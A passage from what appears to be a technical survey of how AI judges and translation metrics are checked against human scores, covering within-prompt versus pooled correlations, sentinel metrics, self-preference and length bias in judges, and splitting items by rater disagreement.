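Within-prompt figures can also mislead, because they depend on which answers are compared. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. These figures rose because the judge agreed with the reference on 98.2% of the untied pairs that included a bad answer, and these easy pairs outweighed the harder ones. The judge had not become better at telling serious answers apart. Grouping by prompt does not prevent this, because the easy comparisons are within prompts too.

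Results vary across data sets. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a test of models that score answers, best-of-four recovery was 86.7%. In a small pilot closer to ordinary use, Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts and GPT-4.1-mini chose among them. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was 2.2%. With only 24 prompts, the recovery figure could easily be far off. Still, four answers from one model are likely to be close in quality, so a judge that does well on answers from very different models may do badly on them.

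### Three ways to group translations

Translation researchers have dealt with the same problem for longer, and their reference scores do come from people. WMT, a yearly machine translation event, runs a contest between metrics, which are programs that score translations. Some metrics are AI judges. Expert translators mark the errors in each translation using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), usually with a penalty of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Several systems translate the same sentences, so the scores form a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each system.

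Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, set out three ways to correlate a metric's grid with the human one:

- No grouping puts every translation in one list and computes a single correlation.
- Grouping by source sentence computes a correlation among the translations of each sentence, then averages over sentences.
- Grouping by system computes a correlation among the translations by each system, then averages over systems.

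WMT's own practice has shifted. It traditionally grouped by source sentence, used no grouping in 2021 and tried all three in 2022.

The choice can decide whether a metric looks excellent or worthless. In this invented example, people score three systems on three sentences, and a metric reads only the source sentence:

| | System A | System B | System C | Metric's score for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
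| Easy sentence | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Average sentence | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Hard sentence | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The metric's correlation with the human scores is 0.89 with no grouping and 1 when grouped by system. It is undefined when grouped by source sentence, because the metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score. Researchers often count an undefined correlation as 0. The metric predicts which sentences are hard to translate, but not which translation of a sentence is best.

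### Sentinel metrics

In 2024, Stefano Perrella and colleagues built metrics of this kind, which they called sentinels, to test whether the methods used to rank metrics were fair. One uses only the source sentence, another only a human reference translation, and the third only the translation being evaluated. All three were trained on human ratings from earlier years. A sound ranking method should place them near the bottom, because each lacks information needed to judge a translation.

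*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) ranks 26 metrics, including the sentinels, on English–German translation in 2024. Without grouping, the source-only sentinel had a correlation of 0.262 and came 13th, ahead of BLEU (0.149) and BERTScore (0.201), widely used metrics that compare the translation with a reference. With grouping by source sentence, its correlation was 0 and it tied for last with the reference-only sentinel.

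With no grouping, the best metric was XCOMET, with a correlation of 0.459. Its correlation of 0.404 within source sentences is better evidence that it can tell translations apart. Subtracting the sentinel's 0.262 from 0.459 would not measure this ability, because a good metric may pick up the difficulty of a sentence in the course of finding real errors. The sentinel's result shows that a pooled correlation of about 0.26 on this data is no evidence that a metric can choose between translations.

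The same check would be easy to run for AI judges. A developer could train a simple model to predict the human score from the prompt alone and report its pooled correlation beside the judge's. On data like Landesberg's, where 81% of the reference variance lay between prompts, a model that perfectly predicted each prompt's mean reference score would reach a correlation of 0.90, higher than any judge tested.

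### A reversal between accuracy and fluency

Pooling over sentences can also change the sign of a correlation. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) compared human ratings of accuracy (how well a translation preserves the meaning) and fluency (how natural it sounds). In the MQM data, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.392 across all translations, but for most source sentences, the correlation among translations of that sentence was negative.

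One of their examples is the sentence "I issued you a refund of the book", translated into German. The most fluent version scored 25 out of 25 for fluency but 23 for accuracy, because it used the German for "gave" instead of "issued". The most accurate version scored 25 for accuracy but 23 for fluency, because it used a tense that Germans mostly keep for formal writing. A third version fell between them on both. Over a whole corpus, differences in difficulty between sentences hide this trade-off, because harder sentences tend to get translations that are both less accurate and less fluent.

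This is close to a true reversal, although, as in the Berkeley data, the direction is not the same in every slice. Lim and colleagues also use the term Simpson's paradox for a second corpus, of translations by Russian learners, where the pooled correlation was −0.085. Most sentences in that corpus also had negative correlations, so pooling weakened the relationship rather than reversing it. Lim and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect as the reason, since 71% of the learners' sentences had the top score for accuracy and 64% for fluency.

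Selection may produce part of the trade-off between accuracy and fluency. If only translations of about the same overall quality enter the data, the more accurate ones must be less fluent. Overall quality is then a collider, because it depends on both. A simulation by Lim and colleagues fits this account, since the negative correlations were stronger when they kept only the best tenth of the candidate translations. The trade-off is still real for someone choosing among good translations.

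This study did not test any AI judges, but its result matters for checking them. A judge that reproduced the human fluency ratings exactly and ignored meaning would have a pooled correlation of 0.392 with the human accuracy ratings in the MQM data, and a developer might conclude that it could detect mistranslations. But if the developer used it to choose among translations of the same sentence, it would tend to pick the less accurate ones.

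Accuracy and fluency can still conflict after each system's scores are averaged. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025), accuracy and fluency scores favored different systems in 26% to 33% of pairs, depending on the data set. The systems in WMT's data also differed more in accuracy than in fluency (an average variance of 0.36 against 0.12), so the overall human ranking matched the accuracy ranking on 96% of pairs and the fluency ranking on 76%. This gives an advantage to metrics that focus on accuracy. When the researchers substituted artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, the figures became 62% and 82%. As with the bad answers on Chatbot Arena, the choice of candidates partly determined which metric looked best.

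### Correlating differences

Grouping by source sentence removes between-sentence agreement, but it leaves small groups, often of about 15 translations, with many tied scores. In the 2022 data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, human raters gave equal scores to up to 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence, mostly because neither translation contained an error. A metric based on GPT-4 gave equal scores to 47% to 70% of pairs, while metrics that predict a decimal score almost never did.

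Some of those ties are correct, and common versions of Kendall's tau handle them badly. Suppose people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which puts one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which separates the six pairs that people tied. Three versions of tau that WMT has used give the second metric a perfect 1 and the first only 0.78. Tau is also undefined when a metric ties every translation of a sentence. Researchers drop that sentence, so a metric can get a higher average by tying all the translations of the sentences where they are hardest to rank.

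Deutsch and colleagues propose pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a metric either orders correctly or correctly ties. So that metrics that never tie are treated fairly, they count score differences below a threshold as ties and choose the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy. This closes the loophole, but scores still need to be compared with the score for tying every pair. On the 2024 English–German data, the source-only sentinel tied every pair and scored 0.429, because people had tied 42.9% of them. BLEU scored 0.431 and the best metric 0.542.

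DiIanni and Deutsch suggest correlating differences instead, a method they call Pairwise Difference Pearson. For each pair of translations of the same source sentence, they compute the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores. They include each pair in both orders so that the result does not depend on which translation comes first. Then they pool the pairs from all sentences and compute the Pearson correlation between the human differences and the metric differences.

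Subtracting one translation's score from another's cancels the sentence average that both contain, leaving only the deviations. When every sentence has the same number of translations, the resulting correlation equals Landesberg's within-prompt correlation, which came from a separate line of research. With N translations, the products of the paired differences for a sentence add up to 2N times the sum of the products of the deviations. The same factor appears in both variances, so it cancels.

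Using the list of differences weights the sentences differently from averaging the separate correlations. If every translation of a sentence is perfect except for one with a misplaced comma, the correlation for that sentence depends entirely on the comma. The average gives that correlation as much weight as one from a sentence that half the systems mistranslated, whereas the comma has little effect in the list of differences.

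| Metric | No grouping | Average of correlations by source sentence | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.459 (1st) | 0.404 (2nd) | 0.530 (3rd) | 0.443 (1st) |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.306 (10th) | 0.298 (11th) | 0.517 (6th) | 0.223 (16th) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 (13th) | 0 (joint last) | 0.429 (joint last) | 0 (joint last) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22nd) | 0.196 (22nd) | 0.431 (23rd) | 0.151 (23rd) |

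The sentinel that takes only the translation as input is a harder test, because it can give different scores to translations of the same sentence. It cannot measure whether they are faithful to the source, yet pairwise accuracy ranks it sixth of 26, while the correlation of differences ranks it 16th. DiIanni and Deutsch also treated two extra rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics. On the 2023 English–German data, the correlation of differences ranked them first and second, and pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. This favours the correlation of differences if people are better raters than the metrics.

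When DiIanni and Deutsch added artificial errors to the human scores, a single extreme value distorted the correlation more than it did pairwise accuracy. The correlation was also fairly insensitive to a constant bonus for one system. They consider this a strength because other statistics can detect such favouritism. But it is a weakness for a developer whose judge must choose among answers from different models, because a bonus too small to change the correlation much could still decide many close choices.

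### When between-prompt agreement is the right measure

Pooled correlations have an advantage in precision. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 ways of correlating metrics with human ratings, using six data sets and 32 metrics, 18 of which were language models with different instructions and settings. Ordinary correlation, with no grouping, was best at distinguishing one metric from another. Its rankings of the metrics were also the most consistent between random halves of the data, with an average tau of 0.774, compared with 0.768 for the average of correlations computed separately for each input.

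The lead is tiny, and consistency does not show that a statistic measures the right ability. A metric that detects difficult inputs will detect them in both halves of the data, so its rank will be stable even if it cannot show which of two outputs is better. Gao and colleagues also mention averaging the scores for each input over all systems and correlating those averages, which would measure only between-prompt agreement. They leave this measure out because they think it "has no significance in evaluation".

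That is too strong, because some decisions compare answers to different prompts. Suppose a company deploys one chatbot that gives each customer one answer, and wants staff to review the worst 5% of the answers. The judge then has to rank answers to different prompts, so the relevant statistic is the correlation across prompts for that chatbot, which grouping by system provides. Even the source-only metric in the invented example would be useful for this kind of review, since it identifies the sentences that the systems translate badly.

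Landesberg's data contain a modest example. The experiment assumed that a developer could get reference scores for only some prompts and had to choose which. The gap between the judge's top two scores was almost no help because it was nearly always zero. Adding the judge's average score for the prompt, which is purely between-prompt information, achieved 18% of the possible improvement over choosing prompts at random when a quarter of the prompts could be scored, and 31% when half could. The judge's pick tended to fall well short of the best answer on prompts with low averages.

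Filtering training data with a fixed cut-off also relies on between-prompt agreement. If a developer keeps every answer that scores above 80, and the judge has strong between-prompt but weak within-prompt agreement, the filter will keep most answers to easy prompts and discard most answers to hard ones, which the developer may not want. Keeping the highest-scoring answer to each prompt would preserve the mix of prompts but would depend on the judge's weaker within-prompt agreement.

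When all the models being compared answer the same prompts, differences between prompts don't affect the comparison, because each prompt's average contributes equally to every model's score. Landesberg considers a pooled correlation often appropriate for comparing whole models, since averaging over many prompts removes random errors. But a judge that scored answers only by the difficulty of the prompt would give every model the same average, however high its pooled correlation. The comparison depends instead on agreement between the judge's and the human averages for each model, as in the rankings discussed earlier. Between-prompt agreement matters when the models answer different prompts, because the judge's scores then have to reflect how good an answer is and not merely how it compares with other answers to the same prompt.

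## Whether a judge's favouritism survives a like-for-like comparison

When a judge gives its own model's answers high scores, the judge may be biased or the answers may be good. Comparing raw averages can't separate the two, and differences between domains make the problem worse. Suppose a judge's own model and a rival answer the same coding and writing prompts, with these average scores:

| | People: own model | People: rival | Judge: own model | Judge: rival |
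|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Writing | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

This judge differs from human raters only in scoring weak essays more leniently, whoever wrote them. It seems to favour its own model by 0.05 because that model wrote the weak essays. If the rival had written them, the judge would seem to favour the rival.

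When the models answer different prompts, the mix of prompts alone can make a judge appear to favour its own model. The invented judge from the first section over-scored code by 0.16 and under-scored writing by 0.11. If its own model is good at code and attracts 80% coding prompts while a rival attracts 20%, the judge will over-score its own model by 0.16 relative to the rival, even if it favours neither model in either domain.

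### Holding the answer fixed

One remedy is to compare how different judges score the same answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models, whose judges compared every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures favouritism towards a family. Each comparison shares one point between two candidates, and the average support that judge j gives candidate c is:

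support = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc

Here b_c is candidate c's general strength and g_jc is the extra support it gets from judge j. Comparing a judge's support for its own family f with its support for the other three families gives 4/3 × (b_f + g_ff), which mixes strength with favouritism. Comparing that judge's support for family f with the other three judges' support for f gives 4/3 × g_ff, because the strength cancels.

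| Family | Support from its own judge | Minus that judge's support for other families | Minus other judges' support for this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

Qwen's apparent favouritism towards its own answers shrank by half in the like-for-like comparison, because Qwen had written the best answers. Yi's estimate had been −0.004, which was not distinguishable from zero, but it became positive and as large as Qwen's. Yi had written the weakest answers, which had hidden its preference for them.

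Human annotators did not share the judges' preference for text from their own model family. In a regression on 248 pairs where two annotators agreed on a verdict, the same-family coefficient was 0.38 with that verdict included and 0.37 without it. In the full data, controlling for how predictable each judge found the text cut the coefficient by 61%. The favouritism may work through familiarity, so this drop doesn't make it less real.

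*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a larger study on medical questions, also holds answers fixed. Eight models answered 620 questions from American doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight favoured their own answers, even those whose answers the others ranked near the bottom. The 1.22 figure slightly overstates how far each judge moves its own answer, because lifting one answer pushes the others down. If every judge lifts its own answer by s places, the other seven drop by s/7 on average and the measured gap is 8s/7, so a gap of 1.22 corresponds to a lift of about 1.07.

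No clinicians ranked these answers, so the study can't show how much of the gap goes beyond what clinicians' rankings would show. A judge that gets a medical fact wrong will also approve of answers that make the same mistake, and its own answers are the most likely to make it. That would still be an error in the judge, but a different one from favouring its own writing style.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, applied a similar idea to image captions. They standardised the scores first for each judge, to remove differences in leniency, and then for each caption-writing model, to remove differences in quality. All 12 judges still scored their own captions higher than the average judge did. The size of each gap is hard to interpret because it is measured in standard deviations across the 12 judges, so it depends on how much the other judges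 disagree. Qwen2.5-VL's gap was 0.49, but removing one judge that gave its captions very low scores raised it to 0.93.

### The *Play Favorites* regression

Comparing judges with one another leaves open whether they are all wrong. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the reference. Nine models answered 596 prompts for question answering and summarisation, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained raters scored each answer on six dimensions, and the same nine models scored them as judges. The regression is:

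judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j × human score + γ_j × own + λ_F × family + η_d + error

- α is a constant, and δ_j is how lenient judge j is in general.
- β_j is how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one point.
- γ_j is the self-bias. "Own" is 1 if the judge's model wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
- λ_F is the family bias. "Family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
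- η_d is a constant shift for dimension d, such as helpfulness or conciseness.

So γ_j is how much higher a judge scores its own answer than another model's answer with the same human score. It was positive for the GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and negative for Llama 3 8B. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated the self-bias at around 0.02. But nearly all the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so a bias of that size could decide whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher.

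Self-bias varies by dimension when the regression is fitted to each one separately. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves most on logical correctness, and Mistral Large did so on faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks to the text it was given. Llama 3 8B had a large negative self-bias on faithfulness. Human raters saw almost no difference in faithfulness between the nine models, but the Llama judges gave low scores, especially to their own answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that a figure pooled over dimensions may not represent such a judge's self-bias.

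Most judges also showed more self-bias on open questions than on summaries, but the summarisation prompts came from older data sets that may have been in the judges' training data. The regression fits a single β for each judge across all tasks, so the invented judge that is lenient towards weak essays would get a self-bias of 0.05. Running a separate regression for each task reduces the risk of mistaking such leniency for self-bias.

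### When the human scores are noisy

The main objection to this method is that a human score measures quality imperfectly, and an imperfect control removes only part of the quality difference. Suppose the judge scores true quality exactly and the human score is true quality plus random error. Let r be the share of the variation in human scores, among answers by the same model, that reflects real quality. The regression then estimates:

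estimated self-bias = true self-bias + (1 − r) × (true quality of own answers − true quality of others)

In the *Play Favorites* data, Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.54. A model whose answers are truly 0.04 better than the rest would then show a self-bias of about 0.02 without any favouritism, which is as large as the bias the study reports. Alpha may understate the raters' reliability, since all three gave the same score 81% of the time and most answers scored near the top. But the signs of the reported biases are still a reason for suspicion, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models and Llama 3 8B was among the weakest.

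Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly answered this by replacing the human scores with the average scores of AI judges from a family they had left out of the analysis. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves, and Llama 3 8B was still biased against itself. The replacement scores are unlikely to repeat the human raters' random errors, though they may reflect blind spots that AI judges have in common.

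Random error is also a poor explanation for Llama's result on faithfulness, because it averages out over hundreds of answers. If Llama's answers had been noticeably less faithful, the human averages should have shown it. Either Llama 3 8B scores its own answers too low, or it detects lapses that people systematically miss. Human scores can't show which is true, and neither can any regression that treats those scores as the truth.

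### Beating the gold judges

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated quality from preference by subtraction. If a judge's own answer is better than a rival's by δ and the judge adds a bonus b to its own answer, it prefers that answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference between these probabilities. In practice, it is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate those answers get from a "gold" panel of three other strong models.

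Their clearest case is Qwen2.5-72B against Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave them 50.0%, so Qwen appeared to favour itself by 2.3 points. The gold panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, and by that standard Qwen appeared to underrate its own answers by 2.2 points. With 500 prompts, neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, and the gold panel is also uncertain. On 100 prompts that people also judged, the panel matched their verdicts on 74, and its win rate was 3 points higher than theirs.

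DBG scores are also hard to compare across pairs of models. A bonus of 0.5 raises the win rate by 12 points when the two models are equal, but by only 3 points when δ is −3. And a judge that can't tell good answers from bad will score highly without favouring either model. If the gold panel gives a weak model 8% of the wins and that model judges at random, it gives itself 50% and its DBG score is 42 points. Chen and colleagues report a DBG score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model they tested, and much lower scores for larger ones. They conclude that larger models have less self-preference.

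### Bias or a coin toss

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested directly for random guessing by the judge. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured how likely the judge was to vote for that answer anyway. They then replaced it with another model's losing answer to the same question, kept the same opponent, and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

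| Data and judge | Votes for own losing answer | Excess over votes for others' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading test: Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Reading test: Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Reading test: Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
| AlpacaEval: Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| AlpacaEval: Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| AlpacaEval: Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
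| AlpacaEval: Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| AlpacaEval: Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

In the like-for-like comparison, favouritism disappeared for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was choosing at random, and only shrank for Gemma 2 and Llama 4 Scout. It changed sign for Qwen 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and these results are the most convincing because the reading test has an answer key and the differences are well beyond chance. Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty with hard questions, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

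Among the Qwen models on AlpacaEval, larger models vote for their own losing answers less often, but their corrected excess is higher. Differences in answer quality may explain this too. On open-ended prompts, a strong model's losing answer is often nearly as good as the winner, while a weaker model's may be far worse, and preferring the better losing answer is not favouritism. Matching answers on whether they lost doesn't remove this difference in quality, which would make large models look more biased and small ones less biased.

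### Telling the judge who wrote it

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed prose style from the comparison by having models choose story elements from a fixed list of 200. Ten models each chose 30 sets of 20 elements, and all ten then scored the 300 sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen them. The models' choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a set half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

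Seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections than to the other selections. Across all ten, the gap ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model. Other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly, so quality explains much of its gap. After adjustment for each judge's severity and each selector's quality, the average self-preference was +0.18. It fell to +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same scores. Their apparent favouritism is probably the coin-toss problem again, since a judge with flat scores over-rates its own model whenever that model is below average.

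The adjusted effect turned negative only for originality (−0.13), and that result did not hold in a model that let self-preference differ between judges. In that model, the average across all ten judges was still +0.18, but the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The judges also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The study therefore found no self-preference common to all the judges, but individual judges may still favour or disfavour their own output.

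In a second experiment, the prompt described a selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, whether or not that was true. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 on average, while the true source made no significant difference. The researchers had chosen pairs that each judge had already scored about equally, which largely guaranteed the second result. Measuring the label's effect requires no control for quality, because the same selection appeared under both labels. It also requires no human reference, because the label should not change the score.

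Most judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. When the judges scored research proposals instead of story elements, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

In the medical study, revealing authorship reduced self-preference by 0.09 positions, which seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' result. But the medical study named all eight models. Those names carry reputations, and a model may not connect its own name with itself. Chae and colleagues used no names, so their experiment is closer to a pipeline that asks a model to review "your previous answer".

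### Length-controlled win rates

Length is the other preference that researchers have tried hardest to remove. AlpacaEval compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts in 2024:

probability of a win = σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

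The model term is the difference in general quality between the model and the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Because tanh levels off at 1, an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's gains little from extra length. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%, so the instruction still had an effect, but a smaller one. The correction also reversed some comparisons between models. A fine-tuned Mistral model with long answers had a higher win rate than Claude 3 Opus before the correction (34.9% versus 29.0%) and a lower one after it (30.0% versus 40.4%).

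Dubois and colleagues also tried computing separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then averaging the two. This method was easy to game. When they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only good ones at normal length, its win rate rose by 40.8 points, because one of the two groups then contained only its best answers. The same trick raised the win rate by 8.5 points under the regression, which they had adjusted to resist it.

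### How much of the taste for length people share

Setting the length term to zero removes the effect of length, including any preference for longer answers that people share with the judge. Suppose two models are equally good, one writes answers a standard deviation longer, and φ is 1 for the judge and 0.4 for people. The model with longer answers wins 68% of the time with the judge and 58% with people, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%. Measured against human preference, the correction replaces an error of 10 points with one of 8 points in the other direction. Someone who thinks people are wrong to like long answers may prefer the 50% figure, but they are then no longer using human votes as the standard.

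Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the p-value was 0.07. This suggests that the judge favoured longer answers more than the voters did, but the voters may have favoured them too.

*Play Favorites* tests this more directly. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association practically disappeared once the regression included the human scores, so the human raters had also given those answers higher scores. Controlling for length also did not change the estimates of self-bias.

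In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests a system for answering questions about code, the AI score minus the human score had a correlation of 0.18 with answer length. Length therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in the gap, which narrowed and then widened as answers got longer. The AI judges were harsher than people by 4.9 points on answers under 100 words, 1.2 points on those between 100 and 300, and 3.1 points on longer ones.

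Counting a judge's disagreements with people can make it look biased toward longer answers when it isn't. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which collects human preferences between long-form answers, reports 419 cases in which GPT-4o contradicted people. In 248 of them (59%), GPT-4o chose the longer answer and people preferred the shorter one. If people preferred the shorter answer in 59% of all pairs, a judge that erred at random would produce the same figure. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) avoids this problem by subtracting the judge's accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer from its accuracy when they preferred the longer one. A judge that errs equally often in both cases scores zero, however often people prefer shorter answers.

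Judges differ widely in experiments that edit the answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers padded with filler, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 where zero means no preference, while Claude slightly preferred the originals (−0.12). All four usually recognised that a complete answer was better than a truncated one, so the three were not judging by length alone. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found length bias in three judges but not in a fourth, Skywork, and warns that overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

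Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had judged and rewrote them so that the worse answer became longer and the better one shorter. Of the verdicts that had been right before the rewriting, between 11% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 74% (Auto-J, a model fine-tuned as a judge) became wrong. No people judged the rewritten pairs. The researchers kept those on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human preference, so they assumed that people would not have changed their minds.

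Counting only the verdicts that became wrong also exaggerates the bias of an unstable judge. Across the 12 kinds of bias Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 93 in 4,504, so most of its apparent bias was inconsistency. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, so most of its changes were in the direction the edits favoured.

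## Splitting items by how much human raters disagree

Besides splitting items by properties of the prompt or answer, such as domain, language or length, researchers also split them by how closely human raters agreed. They do this because a judge's apparent error may not be an error if people dispute the item. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach using several data sets. In one, MNLI, five people decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each item 20 times, and the researchers compared its most frequent label with the human majority.

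| Items | Share | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Across all items, the judge seemed to agree with the majority about as well as people agreed with one another. But it fell short of human agreement on the unanimous items and seemed far better than people on the disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that noisy human labels had made the judge falsely appear to match people overall, because a judge that closely approximated the majority would also match human agreement on unanimous items.

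A simulated labeller that chose at random also looked better than people when many items were disputed. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, their agreement on it is zero. A random answer always matches one of them, so its agreement with people on that question can't be lower than their agreement with each other.

This is a good reason to distrust the judge's lead on disputed items, but a similar objection applies to its shortfall on unanimous items. Alpha is 1.00 in the top row by definition, because that row contains only the items on which the five people happened to agree, and a sixth person would not have matched them every time either.

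### A judge exactly as good as a person

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Three people and a judge each label items as pass or fail. Each of the four is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and all items are equally hard.

| Items | Share | Two people agree | Judge agrees with one person | Judge agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three people agree | 52% | 100% | 79% | 79% |
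| Two against one | 48% | 33% | 56% | 68% |
| All items | 100% | 68% | 68% | 74% |

The judge is no better or worse than a person, but it looks 21 points worse on the unanimous items and 23 points better on the split ones, even when compared with one person at a time. These two errors cancel over all items, where both figures are 68%. Unlike in the earlier cancellations, the pooled figure is right and the figures for the two groups are misleading. This is because disagreement depends on the raters' slips, so choosing items by disagreement selects on a common effect.

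The last column contains a separate distortion. The majority of three people is right about 90% of the time, so it is easier to agree with than one person. The judge agrees with the majority on 74% of items, while two people agree with each other on 68%, which makes the judge look superhuman even in the unsplit data. But a fourth person would also agree with the majority on 74% of items overall, and on 79% and 68% in the two slices.

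The example also limits what researchers can infer when a judge does better on items with more human agreement. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five human labels for each turn of a conversation, and about a quarter of the turns had unanimous labels. The judge's agreement with the most common label rose strongly with human agreement, which the paper presents as proof that human disagreement measures difficulty. It probably does, but the same pattern appears in the table above, where all items are equally hard. The judge there matches the majority more often on unanimous items (79% against 68%) because the majority label is less reliable when people split.

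### Three software-engineering benchmarks

Junda He and colleagues, in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured both distortions on real data by reanalysing three benchmarks in which several people had rated the same items. For each benchmark, they took the scores of the judge that the original study had found best. This was GPT-4-turbo for short summaries of code, GPT-4 for commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change to code) and Mistral Large for the readability of Java code.

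They sorted items into high, partial and low agreement. The panels differ in size, so the definition of low agreement does too:

| Benchmark | Items | Raters per item | Low agreement means | Share of items | Alpha among people, all items | Same, low-agreement items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries (three criteria) | 1,163 | 3 | All three scores differ | 3–12% | 0.50 to 0.75 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
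| Commit messages: what changed | 400 | 6 | Scores span two points or more | 45% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 400 | 6 | Scores span two points or more | 50% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Readability | 124 | 9 | Under a third match the median | 7% | 0.23 | −0.02 |

The respectable overall alpha of 0.69 for the "why" of commit messages includes 200 messages on which people agreed only weakly. Part of the drop in agreement on those messages is real, and part comes from how the researchers picked them.

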